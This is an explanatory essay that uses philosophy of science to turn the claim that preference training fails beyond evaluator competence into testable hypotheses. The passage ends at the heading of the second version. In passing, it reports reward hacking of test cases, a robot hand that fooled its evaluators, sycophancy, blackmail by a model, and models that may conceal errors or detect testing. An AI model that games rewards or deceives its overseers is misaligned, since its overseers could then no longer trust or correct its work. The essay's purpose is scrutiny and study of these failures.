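# Testable versions of the claim that preference training fails beyond evaluator competence

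## Preference training and the claim that it breaks down

Preference training is a family of methods for adjusting an AI model using judgments about which of its outputs are better. Developers apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. A pretrained model has a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions, and preference training moves it towards output that people rate highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) described it in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as the central method for finetuning the leading language models of the time.

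All these methods depend on an evaluator, the person or model whose judgments supply the training signal. Many writers on AI risk therefore expect preference training to fail once evaluators cannot judge the outputs (the breakdown claim). Opponents of this claim expect that good behaviour learned on tasks people can judge will carry over to tasks they cannot judge.

### How preference training works

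Casper and colleagues divide RLHF into three steps, which developers usually repeat several times.

In preference training, the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and an evaluator picks the best one. Much of the method's appeal is that picking an answer is much easier than writing a good one, and easier than stating a formula for what makes an answer good.

The second step turns these choices into an automatic score. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to read a prompt with an answer and return a single number, r. To connect the numbers to the choices they mostly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking items from paired comparisons. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats it as the standard case. For two answers A and B:

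P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that an evaluator chooses A is 50%. If A scores one unit higher, the probability is about 73%, and a lead of two units makes it about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it gives high probability to the choices evaluators made. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would not change any prediction, and a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself.

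In the third step the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process would carry the model far from the sort of text on which the evaluators gave their judgments, into regions where the reward model's scores are guesswork. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance, between the model in training and the starting model:

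KL distance = the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the outputs y that the model in training writes

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to an output, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave it. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL distance, where β is a number the developers choose. Suppose the starting model gave a certain answer one time in eight and the trained model gives it every time. The KL distance for that prompt is log 8, or about 2.1. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.21 units of reward, so the shift improves the training objective only if the answer's reward exceeds the starting model's average by more than that. Researchers also use KL distance as a rough measure of how much optimisation a model has undergone.

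Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured relative to the starting model's. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model compares the answers, typically following written instructions.

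Training on checkable answers bases the reward on a software check instead of a person's opinion. This is possible where a maths problem has a known solution or a program comes with a set of tests. The check can still be poor. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, recalled in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model tended to hack its test cases.

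Frontier developers use both kinds of reward. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei* (2026) that reinforcement learning now includes objective rewards, like those in maths and coding, alongside more subjective ones, as in RLHF. In another interview with Patel, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas drew the contrast and credited the recent progress to tasks with a "clean reward signal". The breakdown claim concerns only the part of training that relies on judgments, so preference training may have contributed little to a released model's improvement at hard work or to its misbehaviour.

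### True quality, rated quality and proxy reward

In this field, "reward" can mean three different quantities. True quality, written R*, is how good an output is by the standard the developers care about, such as correctness. Rated quality is how good evaluators say the output is. Proxy reward is the automatic score that training optimises, usually the reward model's. The chapter *Reward Modeling* (Manning) describes reward models as "proxy objectives".

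The gap is rated quality minus true quality, measured on the same scale. In the simplest case, it is the share of outputs that evaluators approve minus the share that are correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, while evaluators approve 70 of its answers. The gap is 10 percentage points. After a round of preference training, the model gets 62 right and evaluators approve 85, so the gap grows to 23 points. Developers who see only the approvals will believe the model improved by 15 points, when it improved by only 2.

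Errors can enter at two places. Evaluators may misjudge outputs, which separates rated quality from true quality, and the reward model may predict their ratings badly, which separates proxy reward from rated quality. The breakdown claim is about the evaluators' errors. A reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would reproduce their mistakes, and Casper and colleagues point out that a model trained with it can then exploit the difference between what is good and what people approve. They cite a robotic hand that researchers trained to grasp an object, using evaluators who watched flat images of the scene. The hand learned to block the evaluators' view of the object instead of moving towards it, and the evaluators could not tell the difference.

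### The claim in its holders' words

The best-known statement of the claim is in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new team under Leike, then at OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Techniques such as RLHF work only while people can judge what a model does, and OpenAI expected that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". It concluded that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". Leike made the point more informally to Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He said it was widely believed that RLHF will not scale, since it relies on the assumption that people "really understand what the system is doing in detail".

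That people cannot supervise a task directly does not imply that a model trained on other tasks will do badly at it. OpenAI acknowledged this in a footnote that lists favourable generalisation as a separate assumption that could also break down, and its research plan includes work on how models generalise from supervised tasks to ones people cannot supervise. Read with its footnotes, the announcement is closer to saying that there is no good reason to trust these methods on such tasks than to saying that they will go wrong.

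Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team, wrote more bluntly in *Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that "RLHF will predictably break down as AI systems get smarter." His example is a superhuman system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. A human rater would not know whether the code contained a security backdoor, so training could not reward safe code or penalise unsafe code.

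In their survey, Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable and fundamental ones. They list "Humans cannot evaluate performance on difficult tasks well" as fundamental, meaning that overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. They call the distinction soft and accept that better practice can ease many of the fundamental problems. The robotic hand falls under a tractable problem because its evaluators lacked information that somebody could have given them. The fundamental problem is that people can still judge badly when they have all the information and plenty of time. As evidence, the survey cites work from 2022 in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, despite having unlimited time.

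Aschenbrenner and Casper describe different problems. Aschenbrenner's rater has no idea whether a backdoor is present, and if such raters guess at random, their choices carry no information about backdoors, so training should leave the frequency of backdoors roughly unchanged. Casper's evaluators are wrong in a consistent direction, which is worse because the reward model learns what fools them and optimisation then produces more of it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is about this second problem. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) define hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Their main example is judging whether a body of safety research shows that a new model is safe. They argue that direct training on human feedback is not enough for such tasks,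 since "human approval does not indicate correctness", and that the errors that survive will resemble the ones people fail to notice.

A milder position, that the trouble still lies ahead, has become common among people who work on current models. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seem to him "pretty well aligned". He thinks the hard part is overseeing a system smarter than its overseers, where nobody can obtain the ground truth needed to find and fix a fault. In his view, developers had "not really" met this problem yet. He thought people could still understand what models were doing by reading the transcripts, though an AI assistant was sometimes useful for long ones. Leike, by January 2026 more optimistic than he had ever been, still held in *Alignment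 is not solved* that the field was working "on easy mode". He expects that "a lot of current approaches won't work the same way" once people no longer understand a model's actions on many tasks. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) that much starts to break down once models are "qualitatively very superhuman".

These later statements predict less than the 2023 ones. They are compatible with years of good results from preference training, and both Hubinger and Leike report such results.

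### The expectation that good behaviour carries over

One argument against this claim is that judging is easier than doing. A reader can often tell that a proof is sound without being able to find it. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Zhiqing Sun and colleagues build on this idea by training an evaluator on easy problems, where people can label the answers reliably, and using it to supervise a model on harder ones. They argue that such evaluators "can maintain their effectiveness on harder tasks". If so, the training signal may remain useful on problems that people cannot judge reliably.

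Another reason to doubt the claim is that the trained model may generalise from easy tasks to hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Peter Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy data often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. They concluded that the problem of supervising capable systems "may be easier than previously thought", but cautioned that the benefit may begin to shrink once the gap between easy and hard grows large enough. They could also only use test questions that people had already labelled reliably, since otherwise nobody could have scored the answers.

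The third well-known version comes from OpenAI's own team. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues, uses a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor of a larger one. OpenAI's summary describes the large model as "generalizing correctly even to hard problems where the small model failed". Aschenbrenner helped introduce this line of research and is fond of it. In *Situational Awareness* he observes that RLHF with only English examples tends to produce good behaviour in French and Spanish too, and he hopes that honesty learned in simple cases might generalise in the same way. So he is optimistic about generalisation, and his claim that RLHF "will predictably break down" is about training that needs a verdict on each hard output.

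Amodei's confidence rests on a different kind of training, which uses checkable rewards. When Patel asked him about tasks that nobody can easily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, he was slightly uncertain about them but said that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". His claim could be true even if preference judgments on hard tasks were worthless.

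Bowkis and colleagues are not persuaded by the usual examples of this kind of generalisation. Models write well, but people are good judges of writing, so good writing may show only that the feedback was good. They add that nobody can directly measure generalisation to a task on which nobody can evaluate performance. This counts against confident optimism but does not support confident pessimism either. It is also why experiments on the question have to use tasks whose answers somebody knows but the evaluators do not.

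### "Cannot evaluate", "fails" and "beyond"

Neither side has defined the key terms in the dispute. "Cannot evaluate" covers both Aschenbrenner's rater, who has no idea at all, and the readers in the Casper survey, who caught some critical errors but missed more. None of these authors specifies how accurate an evaluator must be, so one who picks the better of two answers 60% of the time could count as able or unable. That accuracy may be enough for training if the mistakes are random, but it may ruin training if they all favour the same flaw.

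"Fails" is even vaguer. OpenAI wrote "will not scale", Aschenbrenner wrote "break down", and Leike wrote in 2026 only that methods "won't work the same way". True quality might fall during training, stop rising, or rise more slowly than the ratings, as in the example of the 100 questions. A person could fairly call that outcome either a small success or a serious failure. OpenAI also required a solution to include evidence that would convince the research community, so a method could fail by that standard even if all its outputs were good.

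The claim that preference training fails beyond evaluator competence leaves open what must exceed that competence and who the evaluator is. OpenAI and Hubinger compare the intelligence of the model with that of its overseers, while Casper and colleagues speak of difficult tasks, which people already misjudged in 2022. The overseer might be a crowd worker, a leading specialist with a week to spare, or a specialist with an AI assistant. The optimists need a scale of difficulty just as much, because their whole argument depends on the distinction between "easy" and "hard". Hase and colleagues report that the hardest questions differ across several reasonable measures of hardness.

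## Why loose versions of the claim cannot be refuted

If nobody defines "cannot evaluate", "fails" and "beyond", defenders of the breakdown claim can choose the definitions after seeing an experiment's result, so no result can count against the claim. Philosophers of science have worked on this problem for about a century, mostly with examples from physics, Marxism and psychoanalysis. Their work helps distinguish honest defences of a theory from evasive ones.

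### What a theory has to rule out

In *Science* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper recalls noticing in Vienna in 1919 that admirers of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler found confirmation of their theories everywhere. Popper once told Adler, who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority, about a child whose case did not seem to fit. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience.

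Popper illustrates the problem with two men. One pushes a child into the water to drown it, and the other gives his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, the murderer needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the rescuer that he dared to attempt the rescue. Freud's theory also explains both men, the first by repression and the second by sublimation. Popper could think of no human behaviour that either theory would fail to explain. Admirers saw this as the theories' great strength, but he came to see it as their weakness.

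Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun's gravity bends starlight, so stars near the sun should look slightly out of place in photographs taken during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed an eclipse in 1919 and found the shift. If the shift had been absent, the theory would have been refuted. Popper concluded that a good theory forbids certain events, and that a confirmation counts only when the observation could have contradicted the theory. In a footnote, he adds that people must agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory.

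Popper thought psychoanalysis had never ruled anything out. Marxism had made testable predictions that turned out to be false, and its followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Popper called this a "conventionalist twist" and thought it saved the theory only by making it untestable. The breakdown claim is open to both complaints. "RLHF will not scale" rules out very little as it stands, and a defender could rescue a more definite version by redefining its terms after a bad result.

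Popper believed that nearly all scientific theories began as myths, and that an untestable myth can contain important truths that someone later makes testable. Until then, its supporters cannot claim that observations support it. So showing that a loose wording of the breakdown claim is unfalsifiable gives no reason to think that preference training will keep working.

### Predictions rest on several assumptions

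Refutation is less simple than the eclipse example makes it look. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (English translation 1954) that physicists never test a hypothesis alone, only a whole group of hypotheses together. When a prediction fails, at least one hypothesis in the group is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in *Five Duhemian Theses*, 1975). W. V. Quine, in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), rejected the more general belief that each meaningful statement has its own translation into terms of immediate experience. Philosophers often treat the two ideas as one, the Duhem-Quine thesis, although Gillies explains that they are different.

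Suppose researchers predict that preference training with non-specialist evaluators will widen the gap on hard physics questions. Before training, the model gets 60% of the questions right and evaluators approve 70% of its answers. Afterwards the figures are 61% and 71%, so the gap is still 10 points and the prediction has failed. But the researchers derived it from the breakdown claim together with several other assumptions:

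- The evaluators really cannot judge these answers.
- The answer key is correct.
- The reward model learned the evaluators' actual habits, including their mistakes.
- The KL penalty left the model free to change.
- The model is able to write wrong answers that look right.

Any of these could be false while the breakdown claim is true. For instance, if the researchers set the penalty too high, the model would barely have changed during training, and the gap would have stayed near 10 points however bad the evaluators were.

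A defender cannot always rescue the claim, though. *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* (Joy, 1979) argues that readers have often misunderstood Duhem on this point. He denied that an experiment can conclusively refute an isolated hypothesis, but it does not follow that people can save any hypothesis by adjusting something else. In the physics example, researchers can check every item on the list. They can test the evaluators on answers of known quality, ask specialists to review the key, and report the KL distance. A defender who blames the KL penalty also predicts that a weaker penalty will widen the gap, which researchers can test with another run.

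### Fair and evasive repairs

In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Imre Lakatos (1973) pointed out that scientists seldom drop a theory because a fact contradicts it. He described a research programme as a "hard core" of ideas that its supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they are willing to change. For example, when a planet strays from the path Newton's laws predict, astronomers keep those laws. They may suppose that an unknown planet is pulling on it, and calculate where that planet must be.

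Astronomers found Neptune in this way in 1846. Urbain Le Verrier, who had done one of the calculations, later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, and nobody ever found it. His repair was wrong but fair, because other astronomers could test it by looking where he predicted the planet would be. Lakatos contrasts such repairs with those of the Marxists, who explained away rising living standards and revolution in backward Russia. They devised each explanation after the event to protect the theory, and none led to a new discovery.

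Lakatos (1970) gives the exact version in *Science as Successful Prediction*. He considers a series of theories, each of which changes the one before it to accommodate an awkward result while keeping whatever that theory got right. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts a new and unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if observation confirms some of those predictions. A series that is not both is degenerating. He singles out "content-decreasing (linguistic) reinterpretation", which means removing a contradiction by changing what the words mean, so that the theory predicts less than before.

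As soon as somebody proposes a repair, a critic can use logic alone to check whether it predicts anything new, even though it may take decades to find out whether the repair is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls Lakatos's method a radical revision of Popper's criterion, and it is certainly more lenient. Lakatos held that refuting a theory requires a better theory, and that young programmes deserve lenient treatment. He didn't think it dishonest to stick with a degenerating programme, provided that its supporters keep the record public. Defenders of the breakdown claim can ask for the same leniency if they also keep their record public.

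### Reclassifying the task

Suppose a company trains a model on chemistry questions, using evaluators who never studied chemistry, and the share of correct answers rises from 40% to 55%. A critic offers this as a counterexample to the breakdown claim. A defender answers that the evaluators must have been able to judge chemistry, since the training worked. When the critic asks how anyone could have known that beforehand, the defender replies that we learn it from the result.

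On this reasoning, "tasks people cannot evaluate" just means "tasks on which preference training fails", so the claim becomes a tautology, that preference training fails where it fails. This is a clear case of the linguistic reinterpretation Lakatos described.

The defender may still be right about the evaluators. People who know no chemistry might notice a muddled argument and pick the better of two answers 70% of the time, which is more than enough for training to work. Testing them on pairs of answers whose quality specialists already know would show whether they can. The defender can then make a new, falsifiable prediction that training will achieve nothing on questions where the same people pick correctly only half the time.

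Bowkis and colleagues make an argument of this form when they discount models' good writing because people are good judges of writing. The argument is fair if it rests on separate evidence of how well people judge writing. If the only evidence is that models trained on people's judgments learned to write well, the argument is the same as the chemistry defender's.

### Changing what "fails" means

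Preference training could fail by producing no improvement, by hiding errors or by leading to a catastrophe. A defender of the claim who never chooses between these meanings can switch whenever a result counts against one of them. Suppose a critic describes a training run in which correct answers rose from 60% to 70%. The defender replies that approvals rose faster, so the training must have hidden some errors. The critic then finds a run in which approvals and correct answers both rose by two points, and the defender says that two points is too small to count as improvement. When the critic presents a run with large gains and no gap between approvals and correct answers, the defender says that the real worry was always what would happen if such a model ran a power grid.

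These worries are all reasonable, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Casper and colleagues support their claim that people judge difficult work badly by citing studies of evaluators, including the readers who missed most of the critical errors in summaries and people who missed security vulnerabilities that AI coding assistants had introduced. These findings make it likely that ratings exceed true quality on such tasks. They do not show that preference training made the errors more common, much less that it ends in disaster.

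Casper and colleagues are careful about this step when they discuss sycophancy, the tendency of models to pander to users. They note that sycophancy also occurs in models that have only been pretrained, that RLHF can amplify it in some cases, and that the extent to which RLHF causes it "remains unclear".

A defender who chooses one meaning of the claim must accept results that count against it. If the defender has settled on hidden errors, a run with a steady gap is evidence against the claim, even if the gains were tiny.

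### Moving the failure to a later model

The claim that preference training will fail once models are too capable for people to judge cannot be refuted by well-behaved models if it doesn't specify how capable is too capable. A critic who hears the claim in 2023 might point out in 2026 that developers still train far more capable models partly on preferences, and that these models mostly behave well. A defender can reply that they are not capable enough. If the critic asks what test score would be enough and the defender says only that we will know it when we see it, the defender can give the same reply about any later model that behaves well.

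The defender claims that preference training fails at some level of capability. No number of successes can contradict this, because there is always a higher level that nobody has tried. Popper describes the same habit in soothsayers, whose predictions are so vague that they can hardly be wrong.

People who expect preference training to fail in later, more capable models may be making the same claim they always made. OpenAI's 2023 announcement was already about superhuman systems, so good results from weaker systems never contradicted it. People evade refutation when they name a capability level at which training will fail, then name a higher one only because models passed the first without trouble. It is hard to tell whether anyone has done this, because the well-known statements of 2023 and 2024 gave no level precise enough to determine whether a model had passed it.

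The level at which preference training fails matters in practice because, if it works until models match the best human researchers, those models could help people develop its replacement. If it fails earlier, people will have to manage without that help.

A defender can make the prediction testable by replacing "later" with a gap between what the model can do and what its evaluators can judge. Researchers can create that gap without waiting for superhuman models by deliberately using weak evaluators, as OpenAI's weak-to-strong team did.

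### Renaming the method

A developer gives its evaluators an AI assistant that points out possible mistakes, trains a model on their choices, and finds that true quality rises on problems the evaluators could not judge unaided. When a critic cites this as a success for preference training, a defender objects that assisted judging is a different method. The critic asks whether the defender would have made the same objection if quality had not risen.

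Casper and colleagues define a fundamental problem as one that no form of RLHF can overcome. This definition appears to make it easy to argue that any method that overcomes the problem is therefore not RLHF, which would make the claim true by definition.

Casper and colleagues avoid this circularity by defining RLHF separately, by its three steps. The developer with the assisted evaluators carries out all three. An appendix describes the feedback step more realistically and allows for people who judge in groups or use tools to look inside the model. The assisted run is therefore RLHF, and its complete success would show that the problem was not fundamental.

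To refute the claim, a success would have to be complete, or close to it, because Casper and colleagues allow that such a problem can be eased within RLHF and give no figure for when easing it becomes solving it. (They twice write that RLHF "could" fully address such problems, which must be a slip for "could not", since they go on to advise avoiding RLHF or compensating for it.) Their stated reason for calling this problem fundamental is looser than their definition. They write that a solution would mean "no longer using human feedback in the way that RLHF does", and a determined defender of the claim could argue that adding an AI assistant already changes how human feedback is used.

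It also matters whether the claim covers all preference training or only RLHF. RLAIF and direct preference optimisation are both preference training, but they fall outside this definition of RLHF. A success with RLAIF would therefore count against the broader claim but not the narrower one.

### Reading silence as concealment

There is good reason to expect hidden errors from preference training, because the errors that remain after it tend to be the ones evaluators miss, and the same evaluators will miss them again when they search for them.

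When a critic reports that evaluators found no increase in mistakes in a trained model's proofs, a defender can fairly object that the model learned to satisfy those same evaluators. The critic then brings in specialists, who check every step and also find no increase. The defender replies that a clever enough model would fool the specialists too. At this point the defender counts errors as evidence for the claim and a lack of errors as evidence that the model hides them well. Adler's theory could similarly explain both the murderer and the rescuer.

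In a real case of concealment, a robotic hand learned to block its evaluators' view. Researchers discovered this because they knew something about the scene that the evaluators had not learned from the flat images. We can therefore test a claim that evaluators cannot see the errors wherever somebody else can see them, but we cannot test a claim that nobody could ever see them.

A defender who says that finding hidden errors would make the claim more likely must also accept that it becomes less likely when a search that could have found such errors finds none. How much less likely depends on how good the search was.

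### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

The best-known recent complaint of this kind is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, November 2025), by the founders of the AI company Mechanize. It attacks the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have preferences quite unlike ours, and that once they are powerful enough they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. This thesis is far wider than the breakdown claim. It concerns what future systems will want and what they will do with power, while the breakdown claim concerns the quality of outputs when evaluators judge badly, so one can accept either and reject the other.

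Barnett and colleagues want Yudkowsky and Soares's theory to predict something about systems that come before superintelligence. They do not ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence, which they agree would be unreasonable. But if the theory makes no predictions about earlier systems, they write, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee that chatbots this capable would be easy to make friendly, yet maintain that their theory was always compatible with it. Barnett and colleagues suspect that the two have either reinterpreted their old claims or made them so vague that anything would fit. Popper accused the Marxists of reinterpreting their theory in this way, and the psychoanalysts of holding theories that fit everything.

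Yudkowsky and Soares regard a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence about its motives, since developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, which is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. The analogy is a good answer to groundless suspicion. It works less well against the breakdown claim, because preference training selects outputs for seeming good, while nobody picked the colleague from thousands of candidates for seeming generous.

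The essay is not quite consistent. Barnett and colleagues call the theory untestable, but they also argue that it most naturally predicts that people would often catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. No single version of a theory can be both untestable and contradicted by the evidence. They may mean that the natural version has failed and that the version its supporters now defend predicts nothing. If so, they are making the same argument that Popper made about Marxism.

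An online appendix to the book lists six kinds of misbehaviour as signs of alien drives, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a ChatGPT update that made the model very sycophantic. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is distinctly human. S.K., a commentator on the LessWrong forum, responds in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* by citing GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which does seem rather alien. Both sides had committed to little in advance, and without prior agreement on which behaviour would count as alien and which as human, both theories can explain the whole list.

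The essay weakens the breakdown claim less than it weakens the book. Barnett and colleagues think that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in current systems, and they name sycophancy and reward hacking. In both, a model gains approval or reward that its work does not deserve, which is the kind of failure that evaluators' mistakes would produce. Their optimism is based on a cycle of releasing models, observing problems and fixing them, which they credit for making OpenAI's models more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5. This cycle requires someone who can recognise a problem, and there may be no such person for tasks that people cannot judge.

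### Two replies to the charge

One reply is that a sound argument carries weight without data. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one reader held that many arguments about AI risk are "necessarily logical rather than empirical". If a future system logically implies certain risks, this reader wrote, it is silly to answer that there is no empirical evidence. To see how far this goes, it helps to set out the breakdown claim as a deduction:

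1. Preference training makes outputs that evaluators approve more common.
2. On hard tasks, evaluators consistently approve certain kinds of wrong output.
3. The model can produce outputs of those kinds.
4. Nothing else, such as good habits learned on easier tasks, holds those outputs back.
5. Therefore preference training makes wrong outputs of those kinds more common.

The argument is valid, but it makes the conclusion only as probable as the four premises are together. Suppose someone gives each of the first three premises a probability of 90% and the fourth 50%, in each case assuming the earlier premises are true. The probability that all four hold is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 36%. That is enough to justify concern, but not the claim that RLHF "will predictably break down". The figure is low mainly because of the fourth premise, which is the one the two camps disagree about.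 Logic alone can't settle whether good behavior carries over from easy tasks to hard ones.

S.K. separately argues that it would be a bad idea to build a superintelligent AI that had a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of creating a utopia. This is persuasive, but it concerns which risks are worth taking, so someone could agree and still think the pessimists' theory is poorly supported.

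The other reply is that a theory may make no distinctive prediction about the near future. The same forum reader thought the dangerous behaviours might not appear, or might be trivially easy to counter, until systems are very capable. In support, S.K. argues that no known model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model with that aim would gain nothing by trying. S.K. adds that current models probably detect when people are testing them.

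The reply is legitimate, since years of ordinary cars crossing a bridge do not refute an engineer's prediction that it will collapse under a 40-tonne lorry. But the cars do not support the prediction either. Anyone who dismisses the good behaviour of current models as uninformative therefore needs a special reason to count their bad behaviour as confirmation. One partial reason is that developers train models to be friendly, so we should expect friendliness under both theories, whereas blackmail occurs despite the training. This reason is much weaker for sycophancy, which evaluators may have rewarded unintentionally. If they did, sycophancy is evidence about the evaluators and provides little evidence about alien drives.

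This reply is a weak defense of the breakdown claim. Some evaluators already make consistent mistakes, and some models can already exploit them, so if the deduction above applies to any systems, it applies to present ones. The claim can therefore be tested now on a small scale. Defenders have grounds for postponing the test only if their argument requires something more, such as a model that understands its situation and deliberately deceives people. They would still have to specify how to tell when such a model exists.

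Another reader on the forum complained that Barnett and colleagues should have answered the best form of the argument for doom, which does not require alien preferences. Someone else objected that this would no longer be Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. The objection seems right, because a better argument deserves separate consideration but does not make the one it replaces any stronger.

### "It will generalise well" is just as loose

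Optimists can avoid refutation in the same ways. Suppose an optimist predicts that a model trained on easy tasks will generalise well to hard ones, and a critic produces a model whose answers to hard questions became worse. The optimist can say that those questions were too far from the training tasks to be a fair test, that the developers did the preference training badly, or that the next model will do better. Where nobody has found any errors, the optimist can assume there are none, which is the reverse of the concealment argument.

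"Well" is as vague as "fails". It could mean that the trained model beats its evaluators, that it matches a model trained on correct answers, or that people can safely rely on it. The optimists' published statements do not settle this. Amodei put no number on the generalisation he reported, and nobody has specified how far apart easy and hard must be before the benefit that Hase and colleagues found might shrink.

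A stricter optimist could claim that preference training raises true quality at every level of difficulty, though very few people would want to defend this. One carefully checked failure would refute the claim, so by Popper's standard it is much better than "it will generalise well".

Barnett and colleagues' slogan is "You do get what you train for". As an example, they say that a person raised in a culture where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very likely come to think so too. In preference training on hard tasks, though, "what you train for" might mean true quality or the approval of evaluators who make mistakes. If it means approval, the slogan is consistent with the breakdown claim, because developers who reward convincing errors will get them.

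In the earlier example of the model with 100 questions, an optimist can report that the model improved on hard questions, while a pessimist can report that approvals rose by 15 but correct answers rose by only two. Because both reports are accurate, neither person has to change their mind about the claim.

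## Five testable versions and what would refute each

The breakdown claim could mean at least five different things, each of which an experiment could refute. The five versions below are reconstructions. No one quoted so far has stated the claim in these words, though some researchers have published similar hypotheses.

Each version applies to a stated set of tasks and a stated group of evaluators. A few symbols make the wording exact:

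- Q is the share of the model's outputs that are correct, and Q₀ is the same share for the starting model.
- E is the share of the tasks that evaluators get right when they do the work themselves.
- c is evaluator competence, here the share of pairs with one correct and one wrong output in which an evaluator picks the correct one. Guessing gives 50%.
- F is the false approval rate, and D is the part of any rise in F that preference training causes.
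- G is the gap.
- k is the amount of training, as KL distance from the starting model, and n is the number of judgments.

Researchers should measure c before training, on the starting model's outputs. Training may make outputs harder to judge, so competence measured afterwards would already include the effect that some versions predict.

| Version | In symbols | What would refute it | What its denial predicts |
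|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | If Q₀ < E, then Q ≤ E at every k | A model starts below E and ends above it | Q rises above E on named tasks |
| Widening | D is larger at c₁ than at c₂ whenever c₁ < c₂ | D is the same or smaller with weaker evaluators | D does not grow as c falls |
| Threshold | G ≤ g when c ≥ c\*, but G ≥ g + j when c ≤ c\* − w | A large gap above c\*, or no jump below it | G stays small below c\* too, or changes gradually |
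| Reversal | Q < Q₀ when 50% < c < c′ and k ≥ k′ | Q is at or above Q₀ under those conditions | Q never falls below Q₀ |
| No-repair | G ≥ t however large n becomes | G falls below t as n grows | G falls below t by a named n |

### The ceiling version

On this version, preference training cannot raise true quality above the evaluator's own performance on the task. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives a looser form of the idea, warning that people who cannot follow a very capable model's answers might rate correct ones poorly, and that this "could limit the model's potential". No result can refute that warning, because it says only that a limit is possible. The ceiling version instead sets a definite limit, E.

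To test the limit, researchers need to measure E beforehand by giving evaluators the same questions, with the same time and tools they will have when judging. The model must start below E. It must also learn from judgments alone, because training on checkable answers could itself raise the model above E.

Arithmetic shows how the ceiling version could fail. Suppose evaluators answer 45% of the questions correctly, and the model has a 40% chance on each one. The model writes two answers to every question. Both are right 16% of the time, both are wrong 36% of the time, and exactly one is right 48% of the time. If evaluators pick the right answer in 70% of these mixed pairs, the answers they choose are right about 50% of the time (16 + 0.7 × 48). A model that learned to write answers like the chosen ones would do better than the evaluators.

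A model may also combine its own knowledge with its teacher's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student model with 60% accuracy can reach 75% after training on labels from a teacher with 70% accuracy. It explores whether this happens because the two models have different knowledge.

One clear success refutes the ceiling version for the tasks tested, but the success may be small. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports the "performance gap recovered", which is 0% if a strong model only matches its weak supervisor and 100% if it does as well as it would with correct labels. When the task was to predict which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the strong models usually recovered about 10%. Any figure reliably above zero counts against a strict ceiling on that task, but 10% is only weak support for the optimists' view. Optimists should therefore predict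 a margin, for instance that Q will exceed E by at least five points on these questions.

A model that stalls below E only weakly supports the ceiling version, since it may have been too small to learn more. Better support would come from training the same model on preferences from two groups of evaluators, one that scores 45% and one that scores 60%. If the two resulting models level off near those scores, while a copy trained on correct answers goes well past 60%, the evaluators are probably the limit.

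### The widening version

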